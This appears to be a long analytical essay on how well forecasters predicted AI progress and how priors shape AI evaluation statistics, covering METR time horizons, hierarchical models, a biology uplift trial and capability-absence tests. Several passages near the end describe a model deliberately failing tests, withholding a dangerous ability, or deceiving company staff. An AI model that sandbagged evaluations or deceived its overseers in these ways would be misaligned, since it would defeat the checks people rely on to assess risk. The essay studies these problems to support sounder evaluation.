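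On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months left. Unless METR revises the figure downwards, the question will resolve at that figure or higher. The exact answer may also depend on how METR treats cheating, as its result for GPT-5.6 Sol did.

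### A survey that came closer

Forecasters did better when AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed them about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 people with what happened.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
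| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and some participants saw the newer figures.)

Two median forecasts were almost exactly right, and one was too high. The largest error was on hacking, the ability in the table closest to a dangerous one. Epoch AI suspects, from the reasons forecasters gave, that some judged the benchmark to be hard without extrapolating from the trend in its scores, while others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would attract scrutiny.

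Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official danger ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show a lack of skill, and each rating is a decision by OpenAI rather than a direct measurement of capability. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

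AI Digest recruited participants mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their enthusiasm may have helped their forecasts in a year of rapid progress, but participants who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

### Forecasts about biological weapons

The evidence on dangerous abilities comes mainly from two studies, and their results point in opposite directions.

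The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, among other things, when a model would match the best team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

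The mistake also affected their estimates of danger. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models could match the virologists. By their own estimates, the risk was therefore five times their baseline estimate.

The second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, concerned a controlled trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, with or without help from language models. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted them. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to succeed at all three main tasks using only the internet, and 27% with language models as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

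So forecasters underestimated how well a model would do on a written test and overestimated how much models would help people with laboratory work. Anyone who raised all their forecasts of AI's abilities after the first study would have done even worse on the second. It is also unclear whose forecasts to prefer. In the laboratory study, the virologists, who knew most about the tasks, expected 40% of novices with language models to succeed, while the superforecasters expected 16%, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the experts came closer on AI.

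Before they learned the trial's results, the forecasters in the second study put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. By then, o3 had met the condition for which the earlier experts had estimated 1.5%. This suggests that what people say they would believe after a milestone is an unreliable guide to what forecasters believe once it has passed. It doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the two groups consisted of different people and considered slightly different events.

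Parry and colleagues later questioned 65 of the 77 forecasters again. After hearing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. They also forecast a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and the middle half of their forecasts for novices with language models lay between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters agreed closely even though their previous forecasts had been off by about 20 percentage points, but they had all seen the same result and one another's forecasts.

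### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than most forecasts did. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says its timeline was close to the lead author's median when the team began writing, and that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible given its level of detail. Because the scenario describes a single course of events, we can compare its pace with actual progress but can't measure its calibration.

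The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and concluded that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging within categories first gives 58–66%, averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The team prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which it considers less central. In July 2026 the team put the pace at about 75%.

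Even this kind of grading can be hard. The graph the team originally published for its forecast of time horizons contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central trajectory from the model behind it. Readers who relied on the graph got a forecast that was much too fast, although the underlying model did well.

An assessment made before the forecast period ends can also change. In early 2026 the project found that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had predicted. The scenario predicted that this speed-up would reach 1.9 times by the end of 2026. In November METR reported on an investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

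The matching numbers are partly a coincidence, because METR measured the pace of improvement from all causes and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The estimate still surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz places the result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

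The project's forecasts of when AI would automate coding and research moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

Well-known individuals have also missed in both directions. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did. In the other direction, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts that the statistician Nate Silver predicted AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

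Cowen looks much closer to right. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute could no longer distinguish the accuracy of AI systems from that of skilled humans on its benchmark. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models couldn't compete on social and political questions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a separate contest in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

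### Predicting a single measurement

In February 2026 a forum user tried to predict METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 before METR published it. The user combined scores from ten benchmarks into a single measure of ability, then used eight models METR had already tested to relate this measure to the time horizon.

The calculation gave a result far above the 7.9 hours that the user's social media followers expected on average. The user distrusted the result because it rested largely on one benchmark and companies tend to publish their best scores, so the user guessed 8.7 hours instead. Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with results on many benchmarks. Adding these results changed the apparent difficulty of the tests so much that Opus 4.6 fell behind GPT-5.3 Codex, which it had led a few days earlier.

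METR's figure, after a correction in March, was 11 hours 59 minutes, so the followers were about a third too low and the user about a quarter. But METR's figure is itself an estimate, and the size of these errors depends on how METR calculates it. Leaving out the tasks with public solutions reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would have made both guesses too high. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop came from a handful of research problems on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

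### From a record to a prior

A single year of benchmark results can resolve many forecasts but provide little evidence of how reliable the forecasters are. Suppose a panel gives a 20% probability to each of a series of claims, and 40% of such claims come true. If the outcomes are independent, it takes about 22 resolved questions on average for the evidence to favour the true rate over the panel's by ten to one. But if the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, 22 questions provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones, according to the correction that Kaur applies to repeated prompts. Outcomes of questions about AI are likely to be correlated, because one new training method can raise scores on all the benchmarks at once.

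The order in which questions resolve also distorts the record. A question about *when* a model will do something resolves as soon as it happens. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten abilities a 10% chance each of appearing within a year. On average one will appear, and she will seem to have expected it too late, while the other nine can't yet count in her favour. The first biology study asked about 13 capabilities. Soon afterwards, models clearly had one of them and probably had another. This suggests that the experts' forecasts were too late, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The AI Digest survey avoided the problem by asking for scores on a fixed date, and its medians were mostly close.

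An evaluator predicting next year's score on an established benchmark has decent grounds for starting from a trend or a panel's median, provided she allows for large misses in either direction. Those grounds are weaker for abilities that are harder to score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of research tasks that models can do in real work, and he cites data from inside OpenAI and Google. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

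The evidence from track records is weaker still for rare disasters. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so it couldn't be used to decide whose estimates to trust. Waiting for outcomes won't help much either, because we would need about 190 years without an epidemic to favour a 0.3% yearly chance of one over a 1.5% chance by ten to one.

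## How do evaluators set the priors inside their measurements?

Evaluators turn thousands of passes and failures into a published score, and their methods probably contain priors, though forecasters usually treat the score as plain evidence. When METR corrected one such prior in March 2026, the 50% time horizons of some recent AI models fell by up to 20%, although the models and their test results had not changed.

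### METR's penalty on the slope

METR gives each AI model about 230 tasks, usually with eight attempts at each, and marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. It then assumes that the chance of success falls with task length along an S-shaped curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For each AI model, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable.

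Until 3 March 2026 it was in fact looking for something slightly different. Its software chose the values that maximised

10 × log-likelihood − β²,

where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the results, given h and β. The second term is a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often add such penalties to stop a curve from following accidents in the data too closely, but METR describes this one as a mistake.

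The penalty is equivalent to a prior. Dividing the whole expression by 10 doesn't change which values win, so the software was maximising the log-likelihood minus β²/10. If we undo the logarithm, this becomes

likelihood × e^(−β²/10).

The second factor serves as the prior in Bayes' theorem. It has the shape of a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of √5 (about 2.2). So METR was finding the slope that someone would consider most probable after seeing the results if they had expected it to be near zero beforehand.

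If the slope were exactly zero, an AI model would be as likely to finish a 20-hour task as a one-second one. Nobody expects this, and METR concedes that pulling slopes towards zero was not well motivated. The penalty is still in the code, because replacing the 10 with 100,000 was simpler than removing it. The equivalent prior now has a standard deviation of about 224, which is too wide to have any practical effect.

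A prior about the slope can change the horizon. Suppose an AI model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at two-hour tasks. By METR's formula, its 50% horizon is 8 hours if the slope is 1, but 11.3 hours if the slope is 0.8, because a shallower curve falls from 80% to 50% over a wider range of task lengths. For a weaker AI model that succeeds in only 20% of attempts at the same tasks, the shallower slope lowers the horizon from 30 minutes to about 21. METR found the same pattern in its real results, where the penalty had raised the horizons of strong AI models and lowered those of weak ones. The penalty would therefore also have made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

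### Other curves and other tasks

Neutralising the penalty didn't remove the assumption that success follows this curve. The curve makes success practically certain on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail easy tasks. A few such failures are so improbable under a steep curve that the best-fitting curve is shallow.

METR tested how much this matters by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the estimated 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9. (The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.)

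METR then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, because even humans sometimes fail trivial tasks. Another averaged the success rates on tasks of similar length. Across the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5.

To compare the methods, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to an AI model's other results, and checked how well it predicted the results left out. The best predictions came from METR's usual curve with a single slope shared by all AI models. METR had reasoned that pulling slopes toward their average made more sense than pulling them toward zero. It found that predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, up to the limit where all the slopes are equal.

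A shared slope is a much stronger assumption than the old penalty, since it rules out any difference in slope between AI models. But it is better justified, because its value comes from results and it improved predictions that could have got worse. METR's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 with a shared slope, compared with the 11 hours 59 minutes METR got by fitting each model's slope separately. Several other methods, including separate slopes, predicted nearly as well, so the test gives some reason, but not a conclusive one, to prefer the lower figure.

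The choice of tasks can matter even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most AI models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. On four of the public machine-learning problems behind that drop, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%. Even if Opus 4.6 solved these problems fairly, anyone who includes them assumes that they represent the ability being measured as well as the other tasks do.

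The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take within a factor of about three of the "true" length, and that 80% of the lengths its researchers had to estimate are within a factor of four. It tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the corrected horizon is nearly the same with separate slopes (7 hours 38 minutes) as with a shared one (7 hours 51 minutes). The correction is very rough, though. Adding as much noise as the data probably already contain could leave the horizon unchanged or more than double it.

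METR concludes that reasonable choices of method generally produce estimates within its published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. It also concludes that task selection is the largest source of uncertainty.

### Sharing information between tests

METR's shared slope is an extreme case of a common technique called partial pooling. Evaluation results usually come in groups, such as attempts at a question, questions in a benchmark, or benchmarks in a domain like coding. Partial pooling uses a *hierarchical* model, which estimates a success rate for each group but pulls it towards the average of related groups, most strongly where there are few results. A low score on one reasoning benchmark therefore slightly lowers the estimate for another.

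Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have built a software package for this, called HiBayES. Their paper, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), notes that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so evaluators often have to work with small samples. It presents the method as suitable even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

In one example from HiBayES, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and about 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Counting every answer equally gives an overall score of about 78%, because there were many more reasoning questions. HiBayES instead puts the overall score midway between the two domain scores. This amounts to applying the principle of indifference to domains instead of questions, and as usual with that principle, the result depends on how the evaluator divides them up. If the evaluator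 had split reasoning into two domains, the overall score would have been closer to the reasoning score.

The method also needs explicit priors. Luettgau and colleagues state theirs on the log-odds scale, where a success rate p becomes log(p / (1 − p)) and 50% becomes zero. For the overall level they use a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the probability on success rates between about 12% and 88%. For the spread between domains they use half of a bell curve with a scale of 0.1.

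They describe these priors as mildly informative, but the second is stronger than that suggests. With a spread of 0.1, two domains on either side of 50% would typically score about 47.5% and 52.5%. Claude's scores were each about 0.9 from their midpoint on this scale, nine times as far. There were thousands of answers, so the data easily outweighed the prior.

Ten answers might not be enough to outweigh the priors. Suppose that an AI model's average across domains is 50% and that it gets nine out of ten questions right in one domain. Its most probable success rate in that domain is 51% if we fix the spread between domains at 0.1, and 78% if we fix it at 1. HiBayES estimates the spread from the data instead of fixing it, but a small sample provides little information about it. The method therefore depends most on its priors when samples are small, which is also when evaluators need it most.

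Luettgau and colleagues defend priors against the common complaint that they are subjective. They argue that stating a prior lets others criticise it, and that evaluators often know something worth including, such as how earlier models from the same developer performed or how hard the tasks are. They also argue that conventional methods don't avoid the problem, because choosing the values that make the data most probable, without stating a prior, implicitly assumes that all values were equally likely beforehand.

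They also recommend a *prior predictive check*. Before looking at the data, the evaluator uses her prior to simulate results and asks whether they are plausible. With a spread of 0.1, the simulated AI models would score nearly the same in coding as in reasoning. Anyone who had seen real scores would then probably choose a wider prior. The check lets her use background knowledge that she might not have thought to express as a number, but it can't help her with kinds of results that no one has seen.

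After fitting statistical models, evaluators can compare them by how well they should predict new data. Luettgau and colleagues did this with GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, where each AI model attempted each task about ten times. Most tasks had success rates of either 0% or 100%, and a statistical model that gave each task its own success rate explained the results better than one that didn't. This matters for null results because if an AI model tends to either always or never fail a given task, nine more failures after the first add little information.

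*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with other methods and finds that hierarchical models are still rarely used in AI evaluation. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times as stable as those from a standard resampling method. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because an estimate that ignored the data and repeated the prior would be perfectly stable.

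Some evaluators may want to carry over results from earlier tests. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes scoring AI models' answers with a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta prior to answers with more than two possible grades. The method lets evaluators reuse earlier evidence "when justified". If that evidence comes from the model's predecessor, evaluators can't tell from the new scores whether reusing it is justified until they have enough new scores to make the old ones unnecessary.

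### A trial with novices

Partial pooling can change which way a result seems to point, as in the laboratory trial whose results Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76).

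The main outcome was completing three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). Only four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters.

The interval is so wide partly because of the prior the researchers used to design the trial. They expected success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would be enough to detect that difference. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

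After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a hierarchical model to all five of the trial's tasks. The group with language models had done better on four of them, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without. The model estimated a success ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, including ones not in the trial, it estimated 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that language models help at all.

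So the estimate was above 1 even though the observed ratio was below 1. This adjustment is legitimate, since nine successes in total are very little evidence and the other tasks are relevant. But it assumes that language models affect success at different tasks to a similar degree, and the participants' experience gives some reason to doubt this. They got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when they had to assemble DNA, the language models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

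Hong and colleagues say they used "weakly informative" priors, meant to nudge the estimates toward a reasonable range. They don't give the priors' numerical values in their description of the statistical models, but the analysis code is public.

A rough calculation using only the core result shows why a reader might want the numbers. Suppose one analyst's prior is centred on no effect and another's on a ratio of 2.25, the ratio implied by the forecasters' median predictions of 12% and 27%. Both are 95% sure the true ratio is within a factor of two of their central value. After seeing the nine successes, the first would estimate a ratio of about 0.94 and the second about 1.7. The pooled estimate uses far more data, so a weak prior should affect it much less.

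The researchers did check other assumptions by comparing four statistical models, which differed in whether they pooled information across tasks and whether they allowed for differences in participants' skill. The models gave broadly consistent overall estimates, but their estimates for individual tasks varied. The researchers chose among the models by how well each predicted results that had not been used to fit it.

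### Jo and Wilson's demand for a theory

The assumptions so far concern how to estimate an ability from results, but Jo and Wilson think evaluators should first define that ability. They argue that every score presupposes a theory of capability, and they apply four such theories to the same answers from seven open-source language models on eight tasks.

The simplest theory is that capability is average accuracy. A second theory, borrowed from educational testing, is that capability is an underlying ability that can be inferred from the questions a model gets right, with more credit for hard ones. Under the second theory, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but received a higher ability score on the task with harder questions.

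The other two theories divide capability into skills. For example, answering 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction. In one version the skills are separate, and in the other some depend on others. Jo and Wilson assumed that recommending films requires social reasoning. When models recommended films badly, the first version could explain this only by giving them low marks for social reasoning. The second version also included a skill called world knowledge, which could account for some of the poor results, so the same models got markedly higher marks for social reasoning.

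If an evaluator reported only one of these marks, it would depend largely on a list of skills the evaluator drew up before seeing any answers. That list acts as a prior, though it isn't called one, and it is much harder to notice than a bell curve over slopes.

Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of the theories is correct. They want evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" stating what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, and which sources of variation were averaged over or held fixed. They also want evaluators, where possible, to repeat the analysis under other plausible theories and try to explain any differences.

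Jo and Wilson consider two objections. Some developers see benchmarks as engineering tools that need to be quick and simple rather than theoretically sound. Jo and Wilson reply that people later use the scores for other purposes, including claims about safety, which then rest on the same unstated assumptions. Others think a benchmark should be judged by how well it predicts what happens in real use. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction matters, but see it as a complement to an explicit theory. This second reply seems right for dangerous abilities, because the relevant real-world outcomes are rare and evaluators are trying to prevent them.

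### How far the defences reach

Evaluators thus defend their priors mainly by predictive success, by checking how sensitive the result is, and by disclosure.

Predictive success is the best of these, because a bad prior can fail the test. It gives a good reason to prefer a shared slope to slopes pulled towards zero, at least for predicting results on tasks like METR's. But the held-out tasks came from the same collection as those used in the fit. None of the held-out tasks takes longer than about 30 hours, so curves that predict them equally well can diverge beyond that point. Forecasters have the same problem with rival growth curves.

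A sensitivity check can show that a disagreement doesn't matter. If all the reasonable curves put an AI model's horizon between 8 and 12 hours, and a company would take the same precautions anywhere in that range, its staff don't need to agree on a curve. When the check reveals a large difference, as with METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, it at least shows which assumption needs defending. But the check covers only the alternatives somebody tried. All of METR's curves measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, so agreement among them is no evidence that human time is a good measure.

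Disclosing a prior lets other people run the other two checks, but it doesn't support the prior by itself, since a clearly stated prior may still be a bad one. Because METR published its formula, anyone can work out how strong the slope penalty was and see that it favoured an absurd value. A reader told only that a prior is "weakly informative" has to go to the code to do this.

All three stop working when the question is about an ability unlike the ones tested. A METR researcher reports that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because AI models perceive screens poorly. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly track the work involved, and an AI model's success. Predicting more of METR's software results, or fitting more curves to them, could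 not have revealed either fact.

METR's tasks are also self-contained and involve no continuing interaction with a human, so an evaluator who wants to know whether an AI model could deceive a company's staff for months has no held-out results to predict. She can still get a number from a hierarchical model, which would start the new ability near the average of the tested ones. But that number is only as good as her reason for grouping the new ability with the others. Hong and colleagues caution that their own estimate may not be suitable as a measure of the worst-case risk from frontier models, or of what people could do with better tools built around them.

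The defences may not work even for an ability that the evaluator tested, if the AI model fails the tests on purpose. A curve fitted to these deliberate failures will predict further ones very well. Reasonable changes to the curve will barely alter the estimate, and others who are given the full method will be able to reproduce it.

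## What can be decided when no prior is agreed?

A company or regulator often has to make a decision about a model while evaluators still disagree about the prior. It could limit in advance how often its tests will pass a dangerous model, act only when every disputed prior leads to the same decision, or reason from the most pessimistic prior that fits what everyone accepts. It could also set how much evidence a developer must supply. Evaluators can keep their different priors under any of these methods, but someone has to settle another question instead, such as what success rate to tolerate or how bad a mistake would be.

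### Limiting the error rate

Scientists often test hypotheses without assigning them prior probabilities. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this approach to dangerous AI capabilities in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The evaluator picks a threshold p₀ for the model's success rate and assumes at first that the true rate is at least p₀. She rejects that assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely in testing that a model with a true rate of p₀ would seldom do as badly.

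A model exactly at the threshold would fail all n trials with probability (1 − p₀)^n. If she is willing to pass 5% of such models by mistake, she can conclude from a clean result that the rate is below p₀ when

(1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05.

Solving for p₀ gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, which is the highest success rate that a run of n trials with no successes does not rule out at the 5% level. Kaur calculates that this limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, after 520 such trials. After 2,100 it is 0.14%. A single success in 520 trials would raise the limit to about 0.9%.

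Although 0.57% is called a 95% confidence bound, the rate doesn't necessarily have a 95% probability of being below it. Suppose 950 models out of 1,000 succeed in exactly 0.57% of attempts and the other 50 can't do the task at all. All 50 incapable models will pass the test, along with about 5% of the capable ones, which is 47 or 48. Nearly half of the models that pass can therefore do the task. If only 100 of the 1,000 could do it, about five of them would pass, alongside 900 incapable models. The test wrongly passes 5% of capable models in both cases, but how much we should trust a pass depends on how common capable models are, which is a prior. A regulator who will test many models may be content to know that at most 5% of those above the threshold will pass, but a company deciding about one model probably wants to know how likely that model is to be above it.

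The 5% error rate also holds only if the evaluator sticks to her plan. If she may throw out one bad result and test again, a model at the threshold passes almost 10% of the time. She may stop early if she has fixed suitable stopping rules beforehand, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give such a procedure, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. Testing for several abilities also raises the error rate. If a model is at the threshold for ten abilities and the tests are independent, it has a 40% chance of wrongly passing at least one. The simplest correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive divides the permitted error by the number of abilities. Each of the ten tests then has a 0.5% error rate and needs about 920 clean trials instead of 520 to reach the same bound.

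When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited reports of absent abilities had too little statistical power to support the policy claims based on them. For example, 100 trials in which an ability never appears can show only that its rate is below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 such trials.

Someone still has to choose the threshold, because it can't be calculated. A model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts would meet the 0.57% bound, yet it would succeed about 5,000 times in a million attempts. Someone also has to decide what counts as a trial. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, so it scored 1,640 answers. The card supports an estimate of the rate per prompt, between 0.33% and 3.09%.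 But users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the rate per answer because the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

The choice of tasks and tools can matter far more than any of this. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type. With better surrounding software, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A confidence bound from the first set-up would have been correct only for that set-up. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best performance. An evaluator who concludes that a model can't do a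 task because it failed with the tools provided is relying on a prior about how much improved tools would help.

### Acting only where all the priors agree

Suppose again that one panel puts the probability that a model is withholding a dangerous ability at 5% and another puts it at 30%. An official who can't choose between them could adopt an imprecise prior, which is a set of priors instead of a single number. Here the set would run from 5% to 30%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain how a single cautious assessor could form such a set. She specifies only the probabilities she has strong evidence for and keeps every prior consistent with them. When results come in, she updates each prior separately.

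The official can then take any action that is justified under every prior in the set. A safeguard that costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50 is worth having at any probability above 2%, so it is justified under every prior in this set, and the panels needn't settle their dispute. Now suppose the evaluators run a series of independent checks, each with a 50% chance of exposing a withholding model, and all come back clean.

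| Clean checks | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Is the safeguard worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 30% | Yes |
| 1 | 2.6% | 18% | Yes |
| 2 | 1.3% | 9.7% | Priors disagree |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.3% | No |

New evidence can therefore end an agreement about what to do before it produces another one. In the meantime the official needs another rule, and a common one is to choose the option whose worst expected result across the panels' priors is least bad. After two clean checks, going without the safeguard has an expected loss of up to 4.8 units (9.7% of 50), compared with 1 unit for keeping it, so the official keeps it. But under this rule the most pessimistic prior alone determines the choice, and anyone who gets a more extreme prior into the set can change the outcome. The panels would then argue about which priors to include.

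A very wide set of priors has a worse problem, because evidence may never narrow it. Suppose the official distrusts both panels and includes every prior between 0 and 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 moves a prior of 50% to 99%, but it moves a prior of 0.01% only to 1%, and smaller priors end up lower still. Every posterior between 0 and 1 comes from some prior in the set, so the updated set still stretches from 0 to 1 however much evidence arrives, and the official can never conclude anything.

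One reply is that this result is correct, because someone who has ruled out no prior has no basis for a conclusion, and a precise number would only hide that. This reply may be right, but it doesn't help the official.

Another reply is to allow any initial opinion but limit how strongly it can resist evidence. Under a Beta(a, b) prior, the chance of success on the next attempt after n straight failures is a/(n + a + b). If the official includes only priors with a + b = 2, the chance can start anywhere between 0 and 1, but after 520 failures it must be below 2/522, or about 0.4%. She has learned a lot despite starting with the widest possible range. However, this limit depends on her choice of 2. If she had chosen 20, it would be 3.7%.

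She could also discard priors that predicted the results very badly. Someone who was sure the success rate was 10% would have given 520 failures in a row a probability of about 1 in 10^24, so the official can reasonably disregard that prior.

The last two replies work when the dispute is about how often a model succeeds. They don't help decide between "cannot" and "can, but always withholds", because ordinary failures give the official no reason to reject any prior over these two hypotheses.

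### Reasoning from the worst prior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have faced this difficulty for decades. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor's main protection software was supposed to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Nuclear experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A wider review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler backup system, and the regulators accepted the software on that basis.

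Some of the reasoning seems to have been that people who are fairly confident of 1 in 10,000 can safely treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked when this is justified. They used a result that Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, had set out earlier. Suppose an expert will say only that she has a doubt of x that the failure rate is below y. Many priors fit this statement. The most pessimistic one puts the 1 − x of her confidence on a failure rate of exactly y, the highest she allows there, and puts the remaining x on software that fails every time. The expected chance of failure is then

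(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

No prior consistent with her statement gives a figure above the bound, so two experts who accept the statement can both use the bound even if they disagree about everything else.

To apply this to a dangerous ability, we can count a successful break-in as the "failure". If an evaluator is 99% confident that a model succeeds in fewer than 1 in 2,000 attempts, then x is 0.01 and y is 0.0005, and the bound is

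0.01 + 0.0005 − 0.000005 = 0.010495,

or about 1.05%. Almost all of it comes from her 1% doubt, and a stronger claim about the success rate would hardly reduce it. To get the bound down to 1 in 1,000 from a claim of 1 in 10,000, she would need to be 99.91% confident of the claim.

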